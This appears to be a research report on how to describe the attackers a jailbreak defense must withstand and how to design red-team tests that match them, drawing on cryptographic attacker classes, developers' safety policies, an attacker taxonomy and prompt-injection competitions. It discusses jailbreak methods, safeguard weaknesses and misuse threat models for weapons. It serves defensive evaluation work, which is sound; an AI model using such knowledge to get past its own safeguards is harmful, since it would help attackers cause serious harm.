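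The classes specify no budget, time limit or pass mark, so a claim to resist Class I is hard to test without adding them. For jailbreaks, the classes are mainly useful as a reminder to test with people who know the safeguards from the inside. A former employee who helped build a classifier may remember its blind spots and can exploit them from an ordinary customer account. A company could test for this by asking its own safeguards team to attack the model through the public interface, with the same limits as any customer.

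### What the attacker can send and see

Cryptographers have standard classes for what an attacker can do with the system, and pay less attention to who the attacker is. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker sees only encrypted messages. In a known-plaintext attack, they also have the originals of some messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, they can have messages of their own choice encrypted, and in a chosen-ciphertext attack, they can also have encrypted messages of their choice decrypted.

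A security claim about one of these classes refers to a precise game. In the usual game for chosen-plaintext attacks, the attacker submits two messages of equal length, the defender encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to guess which. Blind guessing wins half the time, so a scheme is secure if no realistic attacker can do noticeably better than that. In the chosen-ciphertext version, the attacker may also request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one the defender produced. Both games have an exact winning condition, so no judge has to decide whether an attack worked.

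Mayrhofer and colleagues argue that accepted attacker models like these help a field by making methods comparable and encouraging stronger ones. They found no common model for phone authentication, where many proposals looked safe partly because their designers assumed weak attackers.

Jailbreak testers could define similar classes by how much access the attacker has. In the weakest class, the attacker sends a fixed list of prompts and cannot change it after seeing the answers. However long the list is, this gives the attacker less access than an ordinary paying customer has, because a customer can read each answer before writing the next prompt. Some systems also reveal which safeguard stopped a request, and an attacker with a private copy of a classifier could practice on it unobserved.

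Access is also easier to reproduce than skill. A tester can give a red-teamer exactly the access a customer has, but can't make the red-teamer only as skilled as an average criminal. The rest of the attacker's description still matters, because two people with the same access may do very different things with it.

Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows everything about the design except a secret key. Nasr and colleagues propose much the same rule for jailbreak defenses. If an encryption key leaks, the user can replace it in seconds and be as safe as before. But jailbreak safeguards generally have no such key. They depend on how the model and its filters respond to millions of possible phrasings, so if an attacker learns a weak spot, the developer may have to retrain the model or a filter.

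### Limits on time, queries and the chance of success

When attackers can do no better than guess, an evaluator can calculate how long a defense will last. Common Criteria gives the example of a numerical passcode that may be as short as four digits. No digit may repeat, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, and a ban on runs such as 4567 removes another 14. The terminal allows about 60 guesses an hour. On average, an attacker needs 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours.

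Cryptographers make more general statements of this kind under the name concrete security. They first fix a game, and so what counts as success. A scheme is then (*t*, *q*, *ε*)-secure if

Pr[*A* succeeds] ≤ *ε* for every attacker *A* with running time at most *t* and at most *q* queries.

Running time measures the attacker's own computation, and each query is one use of the defender's system. In games that random guessing wins half the time, *ε* limits how far the attacker's success probability can exceed one half.

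Suppose a bank attaches a 32-bit tag to each payment order and computes it with a secret 128-bit key. It rejects any order with the wrong tag. A forger can submit orders with guessed tags, or try to find the key at home by testing one key after another. If there is no better method than these two, the forger's chance of success is at most

*q* / 2^32 + *t* / 2^128

where *q* is the number of forged orders and *t* is the number of keys tested. Take a forger who submits a million orders and tests 2^80 keys, which would take a computer testing a billion keys a second about 38 million years. The first term is about 0.00023, or 1 in 4,300, and the second is negligible. The scheme is therefore (2^80, 10^6, 0.00024)-secure. If the bank shuts out the forger after 1,000 bad orders, the chance drops to about 1 in 4.3 million.

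Separating *t* from *q* is also useful for jailbreaks. An attacker can practice on a downloaded model for months without the developer of the hosted model seeing any of it, but every prompt to the hosted model gives the developer a chance to notice the attack and close the account. Bans and rate limits therefore restrict *q* but not *t*. If a test report gives only total hours, readers can't tell how much of the attack the developer could have detected.

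### Why the proof does not carry over

The bank's formula holds only if forgers have no better method. Cryptographers support this kind of assumption with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a well-studied hard problem. The bank might compute its tags with AES, a widely used cipher. A forger without the key should be unable to tell AES's output from random numbers.

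The proof supposes that somebody has a method of forging tags that beats the formula by a clear margin. It then gives explicit steps for turning that method, with little extra work, into a program that distinguishes AES from random numbers. Cryptographers have been trying to write such a program since before AES became a US standard in 2001, without any practical success. Unless they have all missed something, the forging method doesn't exist.

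The guarantee covers every attacker within the limits, including those who use techniques nobody has invented yet, because the reduction works for any successful method. It still depends on AES, so if somebody broke AES, the bank's bound would fail, but the bank would know exactly which assumption had failed and could switch to another cipher.

Nobody has a comparable argument for jailbreaks. It would have to show that anyone who finds a working prompt can also solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. There is no known reason to expect this, and specialists have found jailbreaks in hours or even minutes, which suggests the opposite. Developers train a model to be useful and then to refuse some requests, and neither step forces an attacker to solve such a problem.

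The game is also hard to define. A forged tag is either correct or not, but whether an answer gives real help with a weapon depends on the judge, the request and what the attacker already knows. Even if everyone agreed on a judge, the model would still have to answer a biology student's legitimate questions, which may differ only slightly from an attacker's, whereas a bank can reject any order whose tag isn't exactly right.

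Proofs do exist for narrow cases. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes a filter that checks a prompt repeatedly with different parts erased. If the underlying classifier recognizes a harmful request without any added text, the filter is guaranteed to recognize it after an attacker adds up to a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request so that the classifier misses it, and many jailbreaks do something like that.

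A developer can still state a claim the way cryptographers do, as an attacker's chance of success within a set number of hours and prompts. But that chance would be an estimate based on the people and programs that took part in a test, not an upper bound for every attacker with the same limits. If someone later publishes a working jailbreak, an amateur's chance of success within those limits may rise from almost zero to near certainty.

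## Describing the attacker a jailbreak defense must stop

Many developers already describe attackers in their safety policies, where they state which model capabilities would be dangerous and how they would respond. Twelve developers had published such a policy by April 2026, and Zhang searched all twelve for descriptions of people who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One developer gave a skill level, a time limit and a budget, while several gave no description.

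### Attackers in developers' policies

Magic, a developer of coding models, gives the most detailed description. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious person who has the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. A tester could reproduce this attacker by recruiting such a student and providing the time and computing power. Amazon gives its cyber attacker an undergraduate's understanding of hacking but no budget or time limit. Other policies use terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no attacker for either kind of misuse.

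Four of the best-known developers name these attackers in connection with chemical and biological weapons:

| Developer and date of policy | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate STEM degrees | "a well-resourced team", such as a program with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs |
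| OpenAI, April 2025 | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "an expert" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | None |
| Meta, April 2026 | "low and moderate skill actors", including small cells | "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" |

The first row quotes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. The other rows quote the versions that Zhang surveyed. Anthropic's April version referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the July version refers to "a well-resourced team". The adjectives alone don't show whether the newer attacker is richer than the older one. The July version's footnote about millions of dollars and recent PhDs is more useful because a tester can compare it with a red team's budget and staff.

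Most of these phrases come from capability thresholds, which specify whom a model would have to help before the developer adds stronger safeguards, not whom those safeguards must stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, quotes Microsoft's thresholds for CBRN weapons. Microsoft rates a model as medium risk if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert with a known weapon, high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a STEM education, and critical risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. The risk level rises as the person's skill falls, presumably because a less skilled person needs more help from the model. A robustness claim, however, becomes more demanding as the attacker gets stronger. A developer that mentions novices in a threshold therefore hasn't said whether its safeguards should also stop experts.

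In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says safeguards should resist stronger attackers as the potential harm gets worse. For known chemical and biological weapons, the attackers are individuals and small teams. For novel weapons, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, the attackers include users backed by leading states. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons but doesn't commit to following all the recommendations if competitors don't.

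Google DeepMind compares its CBRN attackers with one of RAND's levels only when deciding how well to guard model weights. It reasons that the low- to medium-resourced people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be as capable of stealing the weights as an OC3 group. That seems plausible, but such people could still try to jailbreak the hosted model without stealing the weights, so the comparison doesn't give a RAND level for the model's safeguards.

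Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes attackers less specifically than some of the company's other writing. It justifies strict filters by citing state weapons programs and "sophisticated actors" who disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It doesn't give these attackers' budget, team size or available time, so a tester couldn't build a matching test from it.

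Naming an attacker let Anthropic hold background checks to the same standard as its classifiers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's bioweapons classifiers did not cover its human feedback platforms for eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. Anthropic concluded in its risk report that many vendors' screening could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 appears to refer to the individuals and small groups in the company's threat model for known weapons.

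Some rules for AI developers also focus on model capabilities. Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR quotes both provisions. A developer could comply with either one without describing an attacker.

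### Six attributes and their tiers

Zhang proposes that developers rate every attacker on the same six attributes. The proposal is a June 2026 master's capstone from Tsinghua University and has no official standing. Zhang drew the attributes from RAND's levels and from earlier work on biological weapons, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

| Attribute | Tiers, from weakest to strongest | Main basis for the tiers |
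|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S1: prompts a model through existing interfaces<br>S2: runs a model independently<br>S3: builds tools and workflows around models<br>S4: alters a model's weights<br>S5: achieves what the field thought impossible | STIX, a standard for sharing information about cyber threats |
| Prior domain knowledge | P1: none<br>P2: knows the concepts and can follow protocols<br>P3: has some specific expertise and can plan<br>P4: carries out work and solves problems independently<br>P5: has complete mastery | Research on how people acquire skills, and on hands-on knowledge in weapons programs |
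| Organizational capacity | C1: one to four people who share all tasks<br>C2: about 4 to 12 with an informal leader<br>C3: 12 to 30 with defined roles<br>C4: 30 to 100 under central command<br>C5: over 100, with institutional memory | A model of terrorist organizations applied to 254 cases |
| Operational infrastructure | I1: publicly available resources<br>I2: access to restricted ones, such as a university laboratory<br>I3: privately controlled, purpose-built facilities<br>I4: large facilities that can operate for long periods | The Diamond Model, a method for analyzing network intrusions |
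| Financial capacity | F1: under $1,000<br>F2: up to $50,000<br>F3: up to $1 million<br>F4: up to $10 million<br>F5: more | Costs of past terrorist and criminal operations |
| Time horizon | T1: under a day<br>T2: up to a week<br>T3: up to a month<br>T4: up to six months<br>T5: longer | Planning times of US terrorists and the length of network intrusions |

A profile takes one tier from each row, or a range such as T1 to T3 where the analyst is unsure. There are 12,500 possible combinations of single tiers.

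Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) gives security analysts common labels for describing attackers to each other. Version 2.1 has 12 types of attacker, such as criminal and terrorist, seven roles, and seven levels of sophistication from "none" to "strategic". Zhang adapted the sophistication levels to AI but didn't use the roles, which could also help describe jailbreakers. STIX has separate labels for the person who writes malicious software, the agent who carries out an attack and the sponsor who pays for it. Similarly, a person who uses a jailbreak to build a weapon may have been unable to discover the jailbreak, and the person who discovered it may have no interest in weapons.

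The lower money tiers are fairly well supported by evidence, since nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin program. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because there are so few expensive cases.

The time tiers are less well supported. They combine terrorists' preparation times with the time hackers spend inside a network before being detected (a median of 14 days in 2025). Only 272 of the 1,360 terrorism cases had usable dates. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources measure different phases of an attack and uses them only as rough guides. Neither source shows how long an attacker would persist against a chatbot that keeps refusing.

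Zhang assessed the taxonomy against a published list of 13 conditions for a good classification, but didn't test whether two people would give the same attacker the same rating. The capstone's two worked examples suggest they might not. In one, a radicalized graduate researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer apps. That sounds like S1, but Zhang rates it S2. In the other, Zhang describes a small criminal group's fluency with AI as "intermediate", the taxonomy's own name for S2, but rates it S3. Developers who use the tiers should therefore publish the facts behind each rating so that readers can correct it.

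### Why jailbreaking skill needs its own rating

Zhang's taxonomy, written mainly for developers of open-weight models, has no separate rating for jailbreaking skill. Its technical sophistication rating covers running, extending and modifying a model, and it puts prompt-based jailbreaks at S1. This is reasonable if anyone can download the weights, because a person who can retrain a model to comply doesn't need a clever prompt. But users of a hosted model can do little except send prompts, and a beginner who pastes in a public jailbreak gets the same S1 rating as a professional who finds new ones every week.

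A developer of a hosted model could add a rating based on the distinction between using and finding weaknesses in the Defense Science Board's tiers:

- J1: asks directly or pastes in public jailbreaks
- J2: adapts public jailbreaks that have stopped working
- J3: finds new jailbreaks for individual requests
- J4: finds new universal jailbreaks.

The developer would have to say which models the rating refers to, since even an amateur may find a universal jailbreak in a weakly protected model.

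This rating has to be separate from the rating for domain knowledge. Suppose a biologist and a jailbreaker each want to make a biological weapon. The biologist works independently in a laboratory (P4) but has never done more than paste in a public jailbreak (J1). The jailbreaker finds universal jailbreaks professionally (J4) but knows no biology (P1).

If a public universal jailbreak works on the model, the biologist can use it to ask about the few unfamiliar steps, and can spot many of the model's mistakes. The jailbreaker has to ask about everything. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that a non-expert would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months. The company also found, in limited testing, that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, often much worse. The jailbreaker would struggle to tell which answers were wrong.

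Suppose the developer blocks the public jailbreak. The biologist loses the only method they had, while the jailbreaker finds another. The fix stops the person who could do more with the model's help, but a test that used only professional jailbreakers would show no improvement. If the developer had averaged each person's two ratings and called both "moderately skilled", nobody could have predicted these different results.

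Researchers also measure the two skills in different experiments. In one Anthropic trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet, although all participants made critical errors. Jailbreaking skill couldn't affect the scores because there were no safeguards. In Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, participants try to get answers to eight biology questions the company provides. An automated system grades how informative the answers are, so participants don't need to understand them.

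Domain knowledge can still help with jailbreaking. A biologist can make a dangerous request sound like routine research more convincingly than someone who is unsure of the terms. Anthropic considered attackers who learn what they need by asking about seemingly harmless topics, and judged them unlikely to succeed because it had designed its classifiers with this tactic in mind. Even so, a tester who measures the biologist's jailbreaking skill on hacking requests could underestimate that skill on biology requests.

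An attacker may also get one of the skills from somebody else. If the biologist and the jailbreaker worked together, the pair would have J4 and P4. The biologist could also buy a jailbreak. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the seller would need customers who never reveal the method and the buyer would risk detection. Its monitoring had found no universal jailbreaks for sale, but Anthropic acknowledges that the monitoring may not have reached the places where people sell them. A description of an attacker should therefore state what they can do alone and whether they have outside help.

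### One scale or a profile

A single scale has the advantage of putting all attackers in order. A developer can say that its safeguards withstand attackers "up to level 3", and a customer or regulator who knows the scale will understand. The scale also makes it easy to compare two models, or to require a higher level for a more dangerous one.

How attackers rank depends on how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Common Criteria sets these trade-offs in a published points table, but RAND's levels don't specify where to place an expert with little money or a beginner with a lot. For jailbreaks, there is very little evidence on how many months of a beginner's time equal a week of an expert's, so any single scale would rest heavily on judgment.

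A profile doesn't require this judgment, but it can't rank every pair of attackers. The biologist has more domain knowledge and the jailbreaker has more jailbreaking skill, so neither is stronger overall. With a profile, the answer to how strong an attacker a model can withstand is a list of ratings, which is harder to remember and to write into a contract than a single rating. Nobody could test all 12,500 of Zhang's combinations, and adding jailbreaking skill would multiply that number by four.

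The main benefit of a profile is that it exposes missing assumptions. A reader will notice if a developer leaves the row for time empty, whereas "a moderately capable attacker" looks complete. Zhang makes a comparison with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. Scores from six rating agencies had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence came from differences in what the agencies chose to include. Two laboratories that each tested a model against a "moderate" attacker could disagree for the same reason, without realizing that one had assumed the attacker had a week and the other six months.

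Developers could get most of both benefits by agreeing on a few standard profiles and numbering them, provided each is at least as strong as the one before on every attribute. "Level 2" would then be short for a full description, and ranking the profiles would not require weighing skill against time. Attackers who didn't fit this order, such as the biologist and the jailbreaker, would still need their own profiles.

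### When a test against one attacker covers another

Profiles also provide a rule for deciding how far a test result extends. Attacker *A* covers attacker *B* if

*a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every attribute *i*

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two attackers' ratings. *B* then has no listed ability or resource that *A* lacks. If safeguards withstand *A*, they should also withstand *B*. Conversely, if *B* breaks them, a claim that they withstand *A* is in serious doubt too.

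For example, suppose a developer hires a professional jailbreaker and an experienced biologist to attack a model for three weeks. The developer wants to know whether the result also applies to Zhang's radicalized graduate researcher, who works alone with access to a university laboratory. Zhang's ratings for the researcher are below, with J1 added for jailbreaking skill.

| Attribute | Red team | Graduate researcher | Is the red team at least as strong? |
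|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking skill | J4 | J1 | Yes |
| Technical sophistication | S3 | S2 | Yes |
| Knowledge of biology | P4 | P3 | Yes |
| Organization | C1 | C1 | Yes |
| Infrastructure | I2 | I2 | Yes |
| Money | F3 | F1 | Yes |
| Time | T3 (three weeks) | T4 (several months) | No |

The red team is stronger than the researcher on four attributes and equal on organization and infrastructure, but it has less time, so it does not cover the researcher. If the developer extended the test to six months, the team would reach T4 and cover the researcher on every attribute.

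Six months of expert work is expensive, so the developer might argue that professionals can achieve more in three weeks than a beginner can in several months. That is probably often true, but the developer would need evidence for it, because the rule deliberately leaves open whether skill makes up for time. The profile shows that this is the only gap in the argument, so the developer knows what evidence to look for.

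For other pairs, a longer test would not be enough. Zhang's second example is a criminal group of five people who want money quickly. The group has higher ratings than the researcher for technical sophistication, organization, infrastructure and money, but a lower one for time. Its domain knowledge is rated P2 and the researcher's P3, but these ratings aren't comparable because the group knows about hacking and the researcher about microbiology. A profile should always name the domain, and a test in one domain doesn't cover attackers in another.

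The rule also assumes that the profile includes everything relevant to the attack. Zhang's attributes omit which accounts an attacker can obtain and how the attacker reacts to refusals and bans, both of which are important for a hosted model. A red team that is stronger on all seven rows above, but has one account with ordinary filters, wouldn't cover a weaker attacker who had stolen a vetted researcher's login. The biologist on the team also wouldn't add much if only the jailbreaker talked to the model and the biologist never read the answers.

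Coverage applies to attackers one at a time, while a popular model may face thousands. Suppose the red team had a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and, as one would expect, failed. If 1,000 weaker attackers each had a chance of only 0.1%, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The red team covers all these attackers, and each is one-tenth as likely to succeed as the team. To make a claim about all of them together, a developer must also estimate how many there are.

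### A completed profile of a lone novice

The attacker that developers mention most often in connection with biological weapons is a person with some technical education but no special expertise. A full profile of one such person might look like this:

| Attribute | Rating | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | | Dozens of usable answers about making a known biological weapon |
| Jailbreaking skill | J1 | Can find public jailbreaks and paste them in, but has never discovered one |
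| Technical sophistication | S1 | Uses chat apps and can't run or retrain a model |
| Knowledge of biology | P2 | Has an undergraduate science degree and has never worked with pathogens |
| Organization | C1 | Works alone, without help from people online |
| Infrastructure | I1 | Has a home computer and equipment that anyone can buy |
| Money | F2 | Has savings of $10,000 |
| Time | T4 | Spends 10 hours a week on the model for 20 weeks |
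| Access | | Can open five ordinary paid accounts, one after another, and can't pass as a vetted researcher |
| Persistence | | Keeps trying after refusals and bans until the accounts or the time run out |

The ratings alone would be too vague for a test. An attacker with $1,001 and one with $50,000 are both rated F2, and T4 covers one to six months. The details narrow these ranges to $10,000 and 200 hours, which a tester can reproduce.

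Bans and identity checks would limit the novice much more than the price of subscriptions. A basic Claude subscription cost $20 a month in April 2026, so five subscriptions for five months would cost only $500. The remaining $9,500 of the novice's $10,000 budget probably wouldn't buy a private universal jailbreak, since Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new one. But a seller who expected several customers might accept less, so a developer who assumes the novice can't buy one should look for evidence about prices.

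It is uncertain whether the profile resembles real attackers. Anthropic lists the characteristics and skill levels of threat actors among the reasons it can't say how much risk its models pose. Records of actual misuse can help by showing that certain kinds of attackers exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them involving biology. But Anthropic selected the most notable cases and can't report attackers it never noticed, so such records can't rule out other kinds of attackers.

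The skill ratings describe the novice on the first day. Over 200 hours, a persistent novice may learn to adapt jailbreaks and move from J1 to J2 or higher, so a test that used a fixed list of public prompts instead of a novice would miss part of the threat. What a J1 attacker can achieve also depends on which jailbreaks are public at the time. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as publicly known if people can readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". If somebody posts a working universal jailbreak in the tenth week, the novice can use it that day even though their skill ratings haven't changed.

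## Designing a red-team test that matches the attacker

Once a developer has described an attacker, it can hire a red team to play that role. The team's skill, time, money and access should be close to those in the description. Where they differ, the developer needs a reason to think the result still applies to the real attacker.

### The attacker in each step of an evaluation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends five steps for evaluating safeguards. The first includes specifying the threat actors, and the later steps depend on that description.

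| Step | What the developer does | What the attacker description affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | Turns a rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks" into a requirement that safeguards prevent it | Whom the safeguards must stop |
| 2. Plan the safeguards | Lists measures that block harmful answers, keep attackers out, and maintain both over time | Which measures would hinder this attacker |
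| 3. Gather evidence | Runs red-team exercises, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks, partly through third parties | Who attacks, for how long and with what |
| 4. Plan regular reassessment | Decides when to test again | Which changes in attackers' tools or knowledge call for a new test |
| 5. Judge the evidence | Writes a justification and shares it with outside reviewers | Whether the red team was at least as strong as the attacker in step 1 |

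*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the steps to an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The attacker in the example is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer checks customers' identities to make it hard for a banned novice to open a new account. The same check would be less effective against a criminal group with a stock of stolen identities.

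The developer keeps testing safeguards after release because, as AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, new jailbreaks will emerge and more people will be looking for them. Regular tests matter most against attackers who rely on public jailbreaks, because a single forum post can change what they can do.

Step 5 can fail even when the earlier steps were done well. A developer might name "well-resourced teams" in step 1 and then cite a test with a fixed list of public prompts, which covers only the weakest attackers.

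### Converting levels into hours

RAND's levels describe time in phrases such as "several weeks", but a developer hires red-teamers by the hour. This report, not RAND, converts those phrases to hours below. It takes "several" to mean three to five, and assumes an 8-hour day, a 40-hour week and about 170 working hours in a month.

The prices are based on *Render Before Reading* (2026), for which Zhang, Baroian and colleagues spent about $20,000 on 144 hours of work by seven expert red-teamers, or about $139 an hour. This Zhang is not the one who proposed the six attacker attributes. The experts were testing a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads for its user. Jailbreaking experts may charge more or less.

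| Level | Calculation | Person-hours | Cost of red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 person × 3 to 5 days × 8 hours | 24 to 40 | $3,300 to $5,600 |
| OC2 | 1 person × 3 to 5 weeks × 40 hours | 120 to 200 | $17,000 to $28,000 |
| OC3 | 10 people × 3 to 5 months × 170 hours | About 5,000 to 8,500 | $700,000 to $1.2 million |
| OC4 | 100 people × 1 year × 2,080 hours | About 208,000 | $29 million |

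A large developer could afford an OC3 test, though probably not for every new version of a model. An OC4 test would require 100 specialists for a year, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

A red-teamer's pay is separate from the attacker's budget. An OC2 attacker has at most $10,000, which is less than the test costs, but someone who works for themselves doesn't pay wages. The red-teamer should therefore get up to $10,000 to spend in addition to their pay.

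The hours probably overstate the time an attacker would spend on jailbreaking, because RAND describes whole operations and someone planning a cyberattack would spend only part of those weeks on jailbreaks. An attacker's level also depends on more than hours. The lone novice profiled earlier has 200 hours, as many as an OC2 attacker, but less skill than RAND expects even at OC1.

### Choosing the red team and paying it

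The Frontier Model Forum lists several groups who could test safeguards, including internal safety teams, external red teams and bug bounty participants. Internal staff may know the safeguards better than any outsider. Bounty participants range from beginners to professionals and can leave at any time, so it is hard to say which kind of attacker they represent. Contractors are the easiest to match to an attacker profile, because the developer can check their skills and set their hours.

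Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on red-teamers who are more competent on average than the attackers they stand in for. This follows from the coverage rule, under which a red-teamer's failure is evidence that weaker attackers with the same time and access would also fail, but not that stronger ones would. An exact match would be ideal, but nobody can measure a criminal's skill precisely, so it is safer to choose red-teamers who are too skilled than not skilled enough.

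If a developer's claim is about novices, a world-class specialist might break the model where a novice would have failed, and the developer may then delay a release or block legitimate users unnecessarily. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". A developer concerned about novices could therefore hire testers somewhat above that level and keep the specialists for claims about stronger attackers.

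A red team that matches the attackers' average skill may also be too weak if there are many attackers, since a few of them will be unusually talented. The red team should then resemble the best attackers.

RAND also asks for stronger testers against stronger attackers, although it is concerned with stolen weights. SL2 requires external reviews, while SL3 requires an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code.

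Red-teamers also need a reason to keep trying. Real attackers may care deeply about their goal, whereas a contractor on a flat wage earns the same whether they devise new attacks or repeat old prompts. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and doesn't hire anyone who owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

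It also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. This keeps people motivated but could distort a count of how many failed, so the developer should report results for everyone who started.

A red team's bonus has to reward what the attacker wants. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked models by prompt injection. The organizers rewarded short prompts so that people would keep improving their attacks. The shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200, and longer prompts earned fewer points toward the top scorers' prizes of up to $8,000. But a criminal doesn't care how long a prompt is, and a participant might have spent hours shortening one that already worked. If an attacker would need to avoid detection, the bonus should depend on avoiding it.

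### Giving the red team the attacker's access

The red team should use the same interface and kind of account as the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers that guard against universal jailbreaks, describes a test in which red-teamers used the model through an API. That suits an attacker who can write programs, but it gives the red team an advantage over someone who types into a chat window. The advantage is acceptable if the red team fails, but if it succeeds, the result is harder to interpret because a chat user might not be able to do the same.

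Knowing the defenses can help an attacker considerably. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. They recommend telling human red-teamers about every defense in the system. To match a particular attacker, the red team needs to know at least what that attacker could find out. This includes any description of the safeguards that the developer plans to publish at release, even if it is still confidential during the test.

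The red team should also be able to send as many prompts as the attacker could. If ordinary customers can send 1,000 prompts a day and the red team only 50, an attack may fail only because of the limit. The developer should record how many prompts each red-team member sends, since one person can send far more than another in the same 40 hours.

Clymer and colleagues let their red team use the internet, other AI models, hired online workers, black markets and a cash budget, as long as a novice could use them too. Attackers can already get AI tools that suggest and rewrite prompts, so a developer that forbids its red team from using them is testing only what attackers could do several years ago.

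Red-teamers usually get feedback that attackers don't. A real attacker who follows a wrong answer may lose weeks in a laboratory, while a red-teamer can submit the answer and get a score. The most realistic test would keep the correct answers secret and penalize every wrong submission. Clymer and colleagues' main example has no penalty but limits people to one submission every five minutes. Another option is to reveal the correct answers in advance, which makes the task easier but solves the problem that experienced red-teamers already know them.

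Attackers and red-teamers also work at different speeds. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. They assume that a novice can use only three answers a day, so an update may arrive before the novice has asked most of the questions. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could ask all of them in an hour, so the developer also updates the safeguards during the test whenever a red-teamer has obtained three answers.

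### Why hours do not simply add up

A total such as "1,000 hours of red-teaming" could mean 100 people working ten hours each or one person working 1,000 hours. The two tests are equivalent only if every hour has the same chance of success, whoever works it. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, either test has about a 63% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the same as the 1,000 weaker attackers in the earlier example.

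But people learn as they go which requests trigger a filter and which approaches almost work. Suppose instead that a person's chance of success in hour *t* is 2*t* in a million, rising from almost nothing to 0.2% in the thousandth hour. One person working for 1,000 hours still has about a 63% chance of success, while 100 people who each stop after ten hours have a combined chance of about 1%.

Skill also varies between attackers. If 2% of people can find the jailbreak within ten hours and the rest never will, one person picked at random has a 2% chance of finding it, even with unlimited time, while a random group of 100 has an 87% chance of including someone who can.

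| Assumption | 100 people for 10 hours each | 1 person for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour has the same chance | 63% | 63% |
| People improve with practice | 1% | 63% |
| A few people succeed quickly and the rest never do | 87% | 2% |

Real red teams probably combine all three patterns, in unknown proportions. Nasr and colleagues' competition suggests that differences between people matter a great deal. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario in a set of 29, but the best participant who tried them all succeeded in only 75%.

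A red-team test should match how the attacker works. An OC2 attacker is one person working for weeks, so the best test is several people who each work alone for weeks. An OC3 attacker is a team of ten who share what they learn. A bounty could easily collect 5,000 hours of work from strangers competing for prizes, but they would have good reason to hide their discoveries from each other, and few might stay longer than a weekend.

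Bounty totals can also include time that participants didn't spend attacking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, because others might have joined just to use the model. Participants also reported their own development time, which is hard to check. A single total is therefore less useful than a separate record for each person. Clymer and colleagues plot a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many of that person's harmful requests had been fulfilled after a given amount of time.

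### What automated attackers can stand in for

Automated attackers are programs that generate jailbreaks and send them to a model, often using another AI model to choose what to try next. They are cheap enough to run after every change to the safeguards, and they can try far more combinations of techniques than people can. Timm and colleagues calculated that their 67 basic techniques could be combined into more than 100 million jailbreaks. Their random search tried only 1,000, at most 0.001% of the total, but few people would write even that many by hand.

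*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human red-teamers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs. But the automated attacks that find these inputs use the model's internal workings, which customers of a hosted model can't see.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with a search program on the 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The program could send up to 800 queries in each.

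| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Search program | 69% |

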